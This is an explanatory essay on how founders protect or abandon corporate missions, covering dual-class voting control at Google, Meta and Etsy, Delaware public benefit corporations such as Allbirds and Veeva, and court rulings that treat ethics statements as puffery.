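Zuckerberg could keep funding Reality Labs after investors turned against it because other shareholders could not outvote him. Most founders who write letters about the long term also keep shares with extra votes, and those shares may matter more than anything in the letter.

### How a minority of the shares becomes a majority of the votes

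In a typical dual-class company, the public buys Class A shares with one vote each, while founders and other early holders keep Class B shares with ten. Google's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2004) describes its two classes as identical except for voting and conversion. Holders can convert a Class B share to Class A at any time, and in most such companies the share converts automatically when they sell it to an outsider.

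Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder holds 15 Class B shares, early investors hold 45, and the public holds 40 Class A shares. Each Class B share carries ten votes and each Class A share carries one, so the founder has 150 of the 640 votes, or 23%. The early investors then sell to the public, and their 45 shares become Class A. That leaves 235 votes, and the founder now has 64% of them without buying any shares.

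If the founder owns all the Class B shares, and those shares make up a fraction f of the company, the founder holds 10f/(1 + 9f) of the votes. This exceeds one half when f is greater than 1/11, so owning about 9.1% of the company is enough for control.

Page, Brin and Schmidt expected to hold 37.6% of the votes after Google's 2004 offering, and all executives and directors together 61.4%. Google told investors that the founders' control would probably increase as shares changed hands. A decade later, Page and Brin together held 55.7% of the votes, according to IBTimes UK.

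Meta is much further along. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document it sends shareholders before their annual vote, gives these holdings for April 1, 2026:

| Holder | Shares | Part of the company | Votes | Part of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | 342 million | 13.5% | 3.42 billion | 60.8% |
| Everyone else | 2.20 billion | 86.5% | 2.20 billion | 39.2% |

### What control lets a founder do

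Page and Brin argued that control would protect Google's mission. Shareholders may remove a chief executive who passes up profit, but they can't remove founders who hold enough votes. On this view, the letter only tells investors how the founders intend to use their votes.

But founders can use the same votes to abandon the mission. Google's founders had those votes both when the company left China and when it built Dragonfly. Other shareholders also bear most of the financial cost of a controlling founder's decisions. When Meta's value falls by $100, Zuckerberg loses about $13.50 and other shareholders lose the rest. That makes it cheaper for him to act on principle, but just as cheap to pursue a hobby. ISS, which advises large investors on how to vote, warned in 2004 that betting on Google's founders "could prove a huge gamble", as quoted in IR Impact's *Google* (2004).

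The founders' own examples had mixed results. They cited three newspaper companies, The New York Times, The Washington Post and Dow Jones, where dual-class shares had protected serious journalism from quarterly pressure. In 2007 the family that controlled Dow Jones sold it to Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation for about $5 billion, roughly 65% above the market price. The Post's controlling family sold the newspaper to Jeff Bezos in 2013. Both families may have chosen good owners, but the protection lasted only as long as they were willing to keep control.

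### Etsy's letter without the votes

Chad Dickerson, Etsy's chief executive, promised in 2015 to keep the company's unconventional philosophy after it went public. In his letter in Etsy's prospectus, he followed Google's example by refusing to give earnings forecasts and asking for patience. People often asked him how he chose between the success of Etsy's community and the success of its business, and he answered that he didn't have to.

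Dickerson was a hired manager, not a founder, and Etsy offered a single class of common stock. It did have a staggered board, in which shareholders elect only about a third of the directors each year, so an outsider would normally need two annual meetings to win a majority.

Etsy went public in 2015 at $16 a share. The price nearly doubled on the first day and then drifted down, according to Reuters' *Etsy heading for biggest gain since 2015 after funds disclose stake* (2017). On May 2, 2017, with the price near $11.40, the hedge fund Black-and-White Capital publicly urged Etsy to consider selling itself. The fund owned only about 2% of the company and had been pressing Etsy privately for months, Bloomberg reported. The fund complained of slowing sales growth and rising costs, and thought Etsy could fetch $15.50 a share immediately or be worth $30 with better management, according to Fox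 Business' *Hedge Fund Pushes Online Crafts Retailer Etsy to Explore Sale*.

Later that day, Etsy reported a small quarterly loss and announced that Josh Silverman, one of its directors, would replace Dickerson, according to Reuters' *E-commerce Site Etsy Names New CEO as Shares Plummet 14%* (2017). Dickerson said the board had decided it was time for new leadership, according to FashionNetwork's *Etsy reports Q1 loss, names new CEO* (2017). Two weeks later, the investment firms TPG and Dragoneer disclosed a joint 8% stake, and the shares jumped more than 20%. By late June, Etsy had announced cuts of about 230 jobs, or 22% of its workforce, according to King's *Etsy Is Reorganizing Its Workforce, Which Includes More Layoffs* (2017). Silverman told King that saving money wasn't the objective and that he wanted less bureaucracy and more focus on growth.

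Black-and-White never had to win a shareholder vote, because a staggered board protects directors from shareholders but leaves them free to dismiss the chief executive. Zuckerberg is safe from both shareholders and directors because he elects the board.

Etsy is still an imperfect test of what super-voting shares would have done. Its early venture investors would probably have held many of them, and one of those investors, Fred Wilson, sat on the board that replaced Dickerson and then became its chairman. The weak results might have worried the board even without pressure from an activist investor.

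Etsy dropped some of the letter's commitments after Dickerson left. By February 2018, it was publishing annual forecasts. It raised its commission on sales from 3.5% to 5% that year and to 6.5% in 2022, when thousands of sellers closed their shops for a week in protest. Sellers as a group may still have gained from the new management, since their total sales rose from $2.8 billion in 2016 to $3.9 billion in 2018.

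### The B Corp label

Etsy also gave up its status as a Certified B Corporation, which Dickerson had cited in his letter as a sign of its commitment to social good. B Lab, a nonprofit, awards this private label to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. The label is easy to confuse with the benefit corporation, a legal form that changes what directors must consider (Delaware's version is the PBC). Gunther (2017), in *B Corporations, at a crossroads*, explains that a company gets the label through an outside assessment but needs its shareholders' approval to adopt the legal form.

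The two were connected because B Lab required certified Delaware companies to adopt the legal form by a deadline. Before the IPO, some of Etsy's largest shareholders had agreed to vote for the change if the board proposed it. That commitment ended when the offering closed, as the lawyer Cydney Posner (2015) pointed out at the time, so Etsy had missed its easiest chance to convert.

In November 2017 Silverman announced that Etsy would remain an ordinary corporation and lose its B Corp label. In the announcement, reprinted in EcommerceBytes' *Etsy Gives Up B Corp Status to Maintain Corporate Structure*, he called conversion "a complicated, and untested process for existing public companies" and said the existing structure gave Etsy enough flexibility. Fortune's *Etsy gets more businesslike but not without losses* (2017) treated the label as a sacrifice to the new strategy. But Gunther had reported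 in April, while Dickerson was still in charge, that the board would probably decline to convert, so the hedge fund's public campaign can't fully explain the decision.

Etsy's risk factors warned that it might lose its B Corp certification "by our choice" and that this could harm its reputation. Etsy could point to that warning if shareholders who valued the certification complained, but the warning didn't give the company a reason to stay certified.

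### Amazon's patience without special shares

Amazon kept to its long-term policy through the dot-com crash with only one class of voting stock. Bezos's stake of about 40% after the IPO protected him in the early years. But his stake had fallen below 10% by 2025, and Jassy, who owns a tiny fraction of the company, could still plan very heavy capital spending for 2026.

A company evidently doesn't need super-voting shares to postpone profit if shareholders believe the profit will come. A chief executive who wanted to give up profit permanently could not win them over that way.

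### The fights over non-voting shares

Founders can also lose control gradually as a company pays employees in new shares that carry votes. To prevent this, Google proposed a new class of non-voting shares, Class C, in April 2012. Every shareholder would receive one for each share they already had, so in a McGraw Hill textbook's example, the price of a $650 share should fall to about $325. The distribution would not change anyone's voting power, but Google could then use Class C shares to pay employees and buy companies without shrinking the founders' majority.

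The plan also would have let a founder sell all his Class C shares, and with them half his stake in the company, without losing a vote. Google therefore added a "stapling" agreement. If Page, Brin or Schmidt sold a Class C share, he also had to sell a Class B share or convert one to Class A. This requirement ended once his holding fell below a set threshold.

Independent directors studied the proposal for 15 months, but the three men had enough votes to pass it themselves. Fortune's *The truth about Google's stock split* (2013) credited Page with being consistent with his 2004 letter. Shareholders sued in Delaware anyway, and Google settled in June 2013, just before trial. It agreed to compensate Class C holders if their shares traded significantly below Class A shares during the first year. They did, and Google paid about $522 million in 2015. Investors evidently put some value on having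 votes, even though they could not outvote the founders.

Facebook proposed a similar plan in April 2016, to issue two non-voting shares for each existing one. Zuckerberg had promised to give away 99% of his shares during his lifetime, and the new class would have let him do this while keeping control. The plan passed with his votes, although most other shareholders opposed it. Shareholders sued, and evidence emerged that Marc Andreessen, one of the directors negotiating with Zuckerberg on their behalf, had been texting him advice.

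Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, days before the trial. Zuckerberg said the share price had risen enough for him to fund his philanthropy and keep control for at least 20 years. The company spent more than $20 million defending the case and paid the shareholders' lawyers another $68.7 million. In both disputes the founders already had the votes to get their way, and extending their control became expensive only because shareholders sued.

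### How the value of founder control changes with age

Several studies have compared dual-class companies with ordinary ones, usually by Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. A higher Q means investors expect management to do more with what the company owns.

Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick (2010) studied American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. On average, insiders held about 60% of the votes but about 40% of the economic stake. Companies were worth more when insiders had a larger economic stake, and less when insiders' share of the votes exceeded that stake by more.

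Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste (2018) followed companies after their IPOs and matched dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. The dual-class companies started with a higher average valuation, measured by Tobin's Q, but the advantage disappeared after roughly six to nine years. Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely (2019) also found that young dual-class companies traded at a premium and were at least as efficient as their peers, but fell behind in profit margins, innovation and output per worker as they aged.

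In 2018 Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, published his staff's analysis of 157 companies that had listed with dual-class shares over 15 years. Nearly half had given insiders control forever, and the others had set conditions for ending it. The two groups had similar valuations two years after the IPO, but after seven years or more the companies with permanent control traded at a significant discount to the others.

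Companies choose their own voting rules, so founders who accept an expiry date may be better managers in other ways. The evidence about young companies is also unsettled, since Broughman concluded that dual-class voting has no clear effect on value at the IPO. Mission-driven companies pose a more basic problem, because a founder who gives up profit for the public good will lower Q just as a lazy or self-indulgent one will. The decline in innovation that Kim and Michaely found looks more like poor management than generosity, but none of these studies measured whether a company had kept its mission.

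### Whether founder control should expire

A sunset clause turns super-voting shares into ordinary ones after a fixed period. Groupon, the discount-voucher company, adopted one that took effect five years after its 2011 IPO. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, recommends seven years.

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel (2017) make the best-known case for such limits. They argue that a founder's special insight may fade as markets change, and that the founder may grow old or pass the shares to less capable heirs, while the shares keep the same voting power. Their main example is Sumner Redstone, who at 93 still controlled about 80% of the votes at the media companies Viacom and CBS, amid litigation over his mental competence. They would let outside shareholders vote to extend the founder's control, so a trusted founder could keep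 it.

Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon (2019) object to setting an end date for founder control at the IPO, because nobody can know then which year will be right. The date may arrive in the middle of an expensive project, and a founder who expects to lose control may sell the company first or start trying to please the shareholders who will soon have power. They prefer to end control after an event, such as the founder's departure or a large fall in the founder's stake. Anthropic's founders accepted a condition of this kind for the special share that gives them control of most votes.

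At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, the investment firm NorthStar proposed moving to one vote per share, ideally within seven years. Meta's board replied that the existing structure lets it focus on the long term. The governance blog corpgov calculated in *Meta AGM Results* that the proposal received 26.5% of the votes, but 85.2% when Zuckerberg's were excluded.

With a seven-year limit, Zuckerberg's super-voting shares would have expired in May 2019, and the investors who wanted him to spend less on virtual worlds in 2022 could have forced him to. But they might not have used their votes to protect teenagers. At the same 2026 meeting, a proposal linking child safety to executive pay won only 11.1% of the votes not controlled by Zuckerberg. Some shareholders may have supported its aim and disliked the method, but the result shows little sign of a majority willing to hold Meta to a mission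 at its own expense.

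## Public benefit corporations and the legal duty to weigh the mission

Super-voting shares protect a mission only while the founders want to keep it. To protect the mission beyond that, founders would have to change what directors owe shareholders. A letter can't do that, because under Delaware law the board runs a company's business unless the law itself or the company's charter provides otherwise.

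The most famous rulings against generous directors involved people who would not argue that their generosity was good for business in the long run.

### Ford's dividend and craigslist's free ads

In 1916 Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends at Ford Motor, which had far more cash than it needed. He planned an enormous new plant and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, although customers were already buying every car at the old price. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10% of the company, sued. Ford justified his decisions by saying that he wanted to do well for employees and car buyers and that profit was a secondary motive, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Dodge v. Ford* (2021).

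A trial court ordered the company to pay a dividend and blocked the plant. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court upheld a dividend of about $19 million but allowed the plant, as Kawaguchi explains. The decision is best known for the statement that a company is "organized and carried on primarily for the profit of the stockholders". Rhee (2023) describes the remark as gratuitous, and the result was milder than the remark suggests. The judges accepted a plant that might take years to pay off, which only postponed profit, but objected when Ford withheld shareholders' money to benefit other people. Ford could probably have defended the price cut too by arguing that cheaper cars would sell in greater numbers. He may also have wanted to deprive the Dodges of money, since they had started a rival car company.

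Nearly a century later, the owners of craigslist made a similar mistake. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled the classified-ads site, charged for only a few kinds of ad, and did not want to earn more from it. The online marketplace eBay bought 28% of the company in 2004 and later launched a competing site. In 2008 they adopted a poison pill, a plan that dilutes any shareholder whose stake crosses a set limit. It prevented eBay from selling its whole stake to one buyer. Newmark and Buckmaster said they wanted to stop eBay from taking over after their deaths and turning a public service into a business.

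The Delaware Court of Chancery rescinded the pill in 2010. The judge admired the founders' wish to serve communities but ruled that they could not run a for-profit corporation for purely philanthropic ends when another shareholder wanted a return.

The judge did not order craigslist to charge for more ads. He also accepted that courts will not question a rational judgment that charity, higher wages or a particular culture will eventually benefit shareholders. But directors must justify a poison pill as reasonable, and craigslist's directors made no serious attempt to show that their culture made the company more profitable. The judge also found that their actual motive for adopting the pill was to punish eBay for competing with craigslist. Better testimony might have changed the outcome, although a pill adopted out of spite would have been hard to justify.

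These cases help explain why founders insist so strongly in their letters that the mission will be profitable. If the founders of an ordinary corporation wrote that they would permanently give up profit for the public good, an unhappy shareholder could use the letter as evidence against them. Page, Brin and Zuckerberg all wrote, as a careful lawyer would have advised, that doing good would serve shareholders in the long term.

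### Two suits against Meta's directors

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, sued in 2022 to make directors consider the harm their company does to others. He reasoned that most shareholders own stock in many companies. If Meta earned an extra $1 billion in a way that cost other companies $3 billion, an investor who owned 1% of every company would gain $10 million and lose $30 million. Zuckerberg, whose wealth is mostly in Meta, would still gain. McRitchie argued that directors who serve shareholders should therefore protect the whole economy.

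In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, the judge, Laster (2024), dismissed the suit. He held that directors must try to maximize the long-term value of their own company for its own shareholders. They can and should consider harm to society when it affects that value, because a company that becomes a pariah will not prosper for long. Laster took harm to outsiders seriously but thought regulation was a much better way to address it than Delaware corporate law. He also rejected the idea that directors may break the law whenever the profit exceeds the fine.

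*Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) found the outcome unsurprising but the opinion's wording too broad. A board with no duty to reduce such harm might still be free to do so, but the opinion could leave readers doubting that.

Meta's directors faced greater risk in a case about oversight. Shareholders accused them of letting Facebook break privacy rules, which had led to the Cambridge Analytica scandal and billions of dollars in penalties. The suit was derivative, meaning that shareholders sued on the company's behalf and any money would go to the company. It was the first of its kind to reach trial under a 1996 ruling on directors' duty of oversight, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026).

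The trial began on July 16, 2025, and the parties settled the next day, before Zuckerberg had to testify. He and the other defendants, who denied the allegations, agreed to a $190 million settlement. The shareholders had once sought $8 billion. KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case* reports that the defendants' insurers paid the settlement. Meta also changed its policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblowers.

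The shareholders could bring this case without Zuckerberg's 2012 letter, and the letter would not have helped him much in his defense. They alleged that the directors had failed to stop illegal conduct, and a statement about connecting the world could not authorize that conduct.

Laster explained in the McRitchie case that founders who wanted a different duty could write it into the charter. He gave the law on public benefit corporations as an example.

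### How the Delaware statute works

The Delaware General Assembly created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. To become one, a company must state in its charter that it is a PBC and name at least one specific public benefit. Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduced negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. The effect can be of almost any kind, including artistic, medical, environmental, religious or technological.

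The statute requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects and the public benefit, but it does not rank or weight them. It therefore does not settle whether a board should give up a tenth of the year's profit for the mission or a thousandth.

The statute also gives directors broad protection. They satisfy their duties to the company and its shareholders if a balancing decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company doesn't count as a conflict by itself. Even a director who fails this test will usually owe no damages. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith, and a failure to balance counts as disloyalty or bad faith only if the director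 has a conflict or the charter says so.

Customers, neighbours and others whom the company affects cannot sue to enforce the balance. Only shareholders can, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares, alone or together. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less, so the $2 million figure applies to any company worth more than $100 million. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, shareholders would have needed about 24,100 shares, which a pension fund could easily buy but most individuals could not afford.

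At least every two years, the company must also send its shareholders a report on how well it has promoted the benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The report must include the board's objectives, the standards it chose to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The board therefore assesses the company against standards it chose itself. The statute doesn't require the company to use an outside auditor or publish the report, though a company can require both in its charter or bylaws.

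Founders could adopt a stricter charter, such as one that treats a failure to balance the required interests as disloyalty and so exposes directors to damages. But directors would have to be willing to serve on those terms, and their insurance would probably cost more.

### Lawful to give up profit, but rarely compulsory

Suppose a PBC that develops AI has finished a model that its safety staff think is dangerous. Delaying the release for a year would cost $2 billion in profit that the company doesn't expect to recover. In an ordinary corporation, directors would need to connect the delay to shareholders' interests, perhaps by citing lawsuits or damage to the brand. PBC directors could decide that the danger to the public outweighs the money. A shareholder who sued would have to show that no sensible person could agree with the decision.

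If the directors released the model instead, a shareholder who wanted them to wait would face the same test. The shareholder would probably lose too if the board had read the safety report, discussed it and concluded that the product's benefits to users justified the risk. The people the model might harm could not sue over how the board balanced the interests, although they might have other claims if it injured them.

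The statute requires directors to consider the public benefit, but it constrains how they decide much more than what they decide. Directors who never discussed the public benefit would have trouble showing that their decision was informed, and a court might order them to reconsider. An employee could also remind the board that considering the public is a legal duty, which is a stronger reminder than a line in an old letter.

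PBCs probably differ most from ordinary corporations when someone wants to buy the company. Directors of an ordinary corporation who decide to sell control may have to seek the highest price, while PBC directors can accept a lower bid from a buyer they trust more. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they thought he was the wrong person to police public debate. That may overstate their obligation, since Delaware courts have let boards reject high bids in favour of a long-term business plan. But a PBC board could openly cite the public's interest as its reason for refusing.

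### How a company leaves

By 2017, a company needed a two-thirds shareholder vote to adopt or drop PBC status, and some shareholders who objected could have a court value their shares and make the company buy them out. Delaware removed these special rules in 2020. A PBC can now become an ordinary corporation the same way it amends most other parts of its charter, with the approval of the board and a majority of the outstanding votes.

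A company's charter may require more than a majority vote to drop the mission. Without that requirement, a founder with a majority of the votes can drop it if the board agrees, and the founder usually chooses the board. Making public benefit status easier to give up probably made more companies willing to adopt it, but it also weakened the commitment.

### One warning for eggs, insurance and shoes

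PBC prospectuses now carry a nearly standard risk factor, in which the company warns that it may take actions that don't maximize its financial results. It adds that directors must consider other people's interests and might not resolve a conflict in shareholders' favour, and that the hoped-for public benefit may never arrive. The company usually warns of lawsuits too. Allbirds, for example, told investors in its annual report to expect "increased derivative litigation concerning its duty to balance stockholder and public benefit interests", as SGB Media reported.

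Six companies that listed between 2017 and 2021 used versions of this warning. The for-profit university group Laureate Education was the first PBC to go public. Their warnings differ less than the benefits in their charters:

| Company and year of listing | Public benefit, in brief | A choice that could reduce profit |
|---|---|---|
| Laureate Education, 2017 | Education online and on local campuses | Keeping open a campus that loses money |
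| Lemonade, 2020 | Insurance with charitable giving built in | Donating more of the premiums |
| Vital Farms, 2020 | Ethical food, good treatment of staff, farmers and animals, and a lasting, profitable business | Spending more on hens than customers will pay for |
| Coursera, 2021 | Worldwide access to affordable education | Free courses for people who would have paid |
| Warby Parker, 2021 | Access to eye care and glasses | Giving away more glasses |
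| Allbirds, 2021 | Environmental conservation | Using cleaner materials that cost more |

The choices in the last column are illustrations. The standard risk factor includes no such examples or cost estimates, so investors learn that profit may suffer but not when or by how much. Lemonade gave more detail than most by describing elsewhere in its prospectus how it would donate leftover premiums.

Companies with the separate B Corp label, such as Laureate and Allbirds, added that a lower score or the loss of certification could harm their reputation. Under this warning, the company may lose money by failing at its mission rather than by pursuing it, which is the concern in the main PBC risk factor.

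The SEC discourages generic risk factors, and this one is nearly generic. Most of it could appear in either an egg company's prospectus or an insurer's with only the name changed. It clearly tells investors that the company may forgo profit, which Amazon's letter did not, so those who object have fair notice. But it is so broad that the company could use it to defend a poor investment as easily as a costly decision made on principle.

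Public benefits also vary in how likely they are to conflict with profit. When Coursera sells another affordable course, it serves both its mission and its shareholders. Vital Farms included lasting profitability among its public benefits. Allbirds' purpose is harder to reconcile with profit, since selling more shoes usually means using more materials and energy.

Allbirds also tried to make its offering part of the mission. In August 2021 it called the sale a "sustainable public equity offering" and proposed standards for other companies to follow. It dropped that description during the SEC's review, before it sold any shares, but still gave investors the ordinary risk factor.

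### What the listed companies gave up

Few PBCs have listed shares, and it is hard to find one that knowingly gave up a large profit for its public benefit.

Lemonade has the most direct arrangement. Customers choose a charity, and the company donates some of the money left after it pays claims. In 2021 it gave $2.3 million despite losing $241 million. The donations may also help the business. Lemonade has argued that customers are less likely to exaggerate a claim if they know they would be taking money from a charity.

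Warby Parker gives away a pair of glasses for every pair it sells and has distributed more than 20 million pairs. It started the programme in 2010, more than a decade before it listed as a PBC, and the programme also attracts customers. Vital Farms pays for its hens to have outdoor pasture and charges shoppers much more than ordinary eggs cost. Both companies may be entirely sincere, but they have rarely had to choose between the mission and the business.

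In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Coursera stopped doing business with Russian institutions, took down courses from Russian universities and offered Ukrainian students free access. It lost some revenue and arguably reduced access to education in Russia, which shows how directors can disagree about what the mission requires. Hundreds of ordinary corporations also left Russia that spring, so Coursera's legal form probably didn't determine its decision.

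Laureate's record looks much like that of any company under pressure from investors. Its board thought the shares were undervalued, so it sold most of its universities around the world and paid much of the money to shareholders. In 2021 it sold Walden University, an American online school, for about $1.5 billion. Students sued Walden in 2022, alleging that it had targeted Black and female applicants for a doctoral programme and misled them about its length and cost. Walden agreed in 2024 to pay $28.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. Much of the alleged conduct took place while Laureate owned Walden, and some took place after Laureate had become a PBC with education as its public benefit.

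Other PBCs failed before their missions could be tested for long. AppHarvest, which grew vegetables in giant greenhouses in Kentucky, went public in early 2021 and filed for bankruptcy in July 2023.

Few of the extra lawsuits described in the standard warning have been filed either. No Delaware court is known to have ruled that directors of a listed PBC balanced profit and mission badly. Boards may be balancing them well, but lawyers also have little reason to sue when damages are unlikely and almost any informed decision is lawful.

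### From wool sneakers to AI computing

Allbirds made some choices that fit its environmental purpose. It printed a carbon footprint on its products, and in 2018 it let competitors use the sugarcane-based foam it had developed for its soles. The company gave up an advantage by sharing the foam, though it also hoped wider use would make the material cheaper.

By the end of 2025, Allbirds had lost $562 million since its founding. On March 29, 2026, it agreed to sell its brand and shoe business for $39 million, less than 1% of the more than $4 billion the company had been worth when it listed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allbirds to Wind Down After Selling Assets for Just $39 Million* (2026). Bloomberg Law attributed the decline to product missteps and competition. A commentator at SGB Media thought the mission had also distracted the chief executive from the product. The company's results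 can't show whether that is right, since plenty of fashionable shoe companies without an environmental purpose have also failed.

Two weeks after the sale, Allbirds announced that the remaining company would rent out computing power for AI. It had no experience in the field, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, but its shares rose more than 700%, according to *Allbirds ditches sneaker business to pivot to AI compute* (Roytburg, 2026). The company arranged to borrow up to $50 million through notes that lenders could convert into shares, bought some Nvidia processors and leased them out for three years for about $2.75 million.

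The directors then asked shareholders to remove the PBC provisions from the charter. In its *Schedule 14A* (2026), the document sent out before the vote, Allbirds said the new business would be "less focused on the public benefit of environmental conservation". The board had also considered how PBC status might affect the company's strategic options and ability to raise money. This is modest evidence that the status can constrain a company, because the directors thought it might hinder them despite their broad legal protection.

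The change needed two-thirds of all votes, more than Delaware now requires. On June 3, 2026, shareholders cast 26,898,660 votes in favour and 28,038 against, according to Allbirds' *Form 8-K* (2026). The votes in favour made up about 85% of the company's total votes. Class B shares, with ten votes each, carried 80% of the total, so their holders could have passed the proposal without any votes from the public. The shoe sale closed that month for $40.7 million in cash, according to Allbirds' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), and the company renamed itself Smartbird.

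Shareholders had little reason to vote no. The shoe business would be gone however they voted, and a no vote would have left the environmental purpose in the charter of a company that leased computer equipment. Still, the company dropped a purpose that was supposed to guide its business as soon as it changed businesses. A new owner of the brand could keep making low-carbon shoes, but the charter would not require it to.

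### Veeva's conversion

Veeva Systems, which sells software to drug companies, listed as an ordinary corporation in 2013 and became a public benefit corporation (PBC) on February 1, 2021. It was the first listed company to make the change, which Etsy had declined to attempt in 2017. Delaware's 2020 amendments made the conversion simpler for Veeva, and about 99% of the votes cast were in favour.

Veeva's public benefit is to make the industries it serves more productive and to create high-quality jobs where it operates. A software company can pursue the first goal by selling good software. Veeva's annual profit rose from $380 million in the year before the conversion to $714 million four years later, so the new duty evidently didn't prevent it from making money. There is also no obvious example of profit that Veeva gave up because of the duty.

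Veeva also had super-voting shares when it converted, but they expired in October 2023, ten years after its listing, and the purpose in its charter has remained since then. This is better evidence of durability than the survival of a purpose protected by a founder's votes, although Veeva has been profitable and its shareholders have had little reason to remove the purpose.

United Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, became a public benefit corporation (PBC) later in 2021, after Veeva. That year, activists also persuaded several large American companies to hold votes on becoming PBCs, but the proposals typically won only a few percent of the vote. Shareholders will evidently approve the change when management wants it, but they seldom demand it themselves.

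### What researchers have found

In *The Future or Fancy?* (2021), Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon studied nearly 300 PBCs that raised money from investors between 2013 and 2019. The companies attracted more than $2.5 billion, much of it from ordinary venture capital firms. Investors who want a high return are therefore willing to fund PBCs, at least while the companies are young and the sums fairly small. They may believe that a mission helps a business grow, or that the legal form changes too little to worry about.

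Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon found support for the less flattering explanation in *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (2021). They read the purpose statements of the most economically important PBCs and concluded that most were too vague and aspirational to have much legal effect. They also pointed out that shareholders keep nearly all the power they have in an ordinary corporation, because shareholders elect the directors and only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duties.

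Reporting has been weak too. J. Haskell Murray checked 100 benefit corporations in states that required them to publish reports and found that fewer than 10% had complied (*An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, 2015). Most benefit corporations are small and private, and some owners may not have known about the rule. A listed PBC has lawyers and a public audience, so it is much less likely to miss the requirement. But Delaware requires less than those states did, since a PBC's report there need not be annual or public.

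None of these studies can show whether PBC status changes what a listed company does. Too few PBCs are listed for a convincing comparison, and founders who choose the form probably already cared more about a mission than other founders did.

### Whether the duty is worth having

Some investors dislike PBCs because directors have more room to spend investors' money on other people, while people who care about the mission complain that directors have too much room to ignore it. Both complaints can be true, because a director who can justify almost any balance between profit and mission is hard for anyone to hold to account. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that "the real test emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Few listed PBCs have yet faced such a test.

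Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, has become one of the most prominent defenders of the PBC. As a judge, he insisted that directors of ordinary corporations must make shareholders' welfare their only goal, and that people who wanted something else should change the law. After leaving the court, he called for much wider use of PBCs, as Laster recounts. The two positions are consistent, because if the law requires directors to put shareholders first, a founder who expects to give up profit has a good reason to choose a form that allows it.

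Strine's argument is strongest for a board that already wants to put the mission ahead of profit. PBC directors can give their real reason for holding back a dangerous product, while directors of an ordinary corporation would have to claim that doing so served long-term profit, even if they didn't believe it. Ford and the owners of craigslist lost in court partly because they wouldn't make that kind of claim.

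## Why courts often refuse to enforce mission and ethics statements

A shareholder who can't make directors keep a promise might instead sue, arguing that the company's statements were false when published and that investors who believed them paid too much for their shares. Companies usually reply that the statements were puffery, meaning too vague or promotional for a reasonable investor to rely on. Judges often agree, even when the company allegedly did the opposite of what it claimed.

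### Vague, hopeful or impossible to disprove

A false statement breaks federal securities law only if it is material, meaning a reasonable investor would quite likely have considered it important when deciding what to do with the shares. Judges are supposed to leave that question for trial unless the statement is so obviously unimportant that reasonable people couldn't disagree. They treat puffery as obviously unimportant, so they can dismiss a case based on it before investors have seen any of the company's internal documents.

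Judges consider how general the statement is, whether it describes a hope or a present fact, and whether evidence could prove it false. "We aspire to treat suppliers fairly" is general, expresses a hope, and is hard to disprove, while "we audit every supplier once a year" is a specific claim about current practice that evidence could disprove. These factors can conflict. "Safety is our first priority" describes the present, and an internal memo might disprove it, but it is very general.

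The rule applies to a founder's letter in a prospectus just as it does to a speech, even though buyers suing under Section 11 don't have to prove intent.

### JPMorgan, Hewlett-Packard and Cigna

After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, shareholders of JPMorgan Chase accused the bank of helping Enron disguise loans as commodity trades. The bank had called its risk management "highly disciplined" and claimed to "set the standard" for integrity. In *ECA v. JP Morgan Chase Co* (2009), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled that these phrases were puffery, partly because almost every investment bank uses them.

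The shareholders argued that a bank depends on its reputation, so statements about its integrity must be material. The judges replied that this confused the importance of a bank's integrity with the importance of its statements about it. An investor may care a great deal whether a bank is honest but learn nothing from the bank's claim that it is.

The Ninth Circuit, another appeals court, reached a similar result in 2017 in *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard*. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, had resigned in 2010 after an investigation into a harassment complaint found inaccurate expense reports. The company's code of conduct, with a preface by Hurd, had urged everyone to meet high ethical standards. The judges called such a code "inherently aspirational", since it told employees how to behave without implying that all of them did. Listed companies also have to publish their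 ethics codes, so a ruling for the shareholders could have turned almost any executive's misconduct into securities fraud.

Regulators sent the health insurer Cigna more than 75 notices about problems in its Medicare business in 2014 and 2015, and in January 2016 they stopped it from enrolling new Medicare customers. Its annual report had mentioned "policies and procedures" for following the rules, and its ethics pamphlet described a responsibility to "act with integrity in all we do". In *Singh v. Cigna Corp* (2019), Judge Cabranes called the pamphlet "a textbook example" of puffery and the investors' suit a "creative attempt to recast corporate mismanagement as securities fraud". He also thought Cigna's warnings about complicated regulations made its statements sound cautious.

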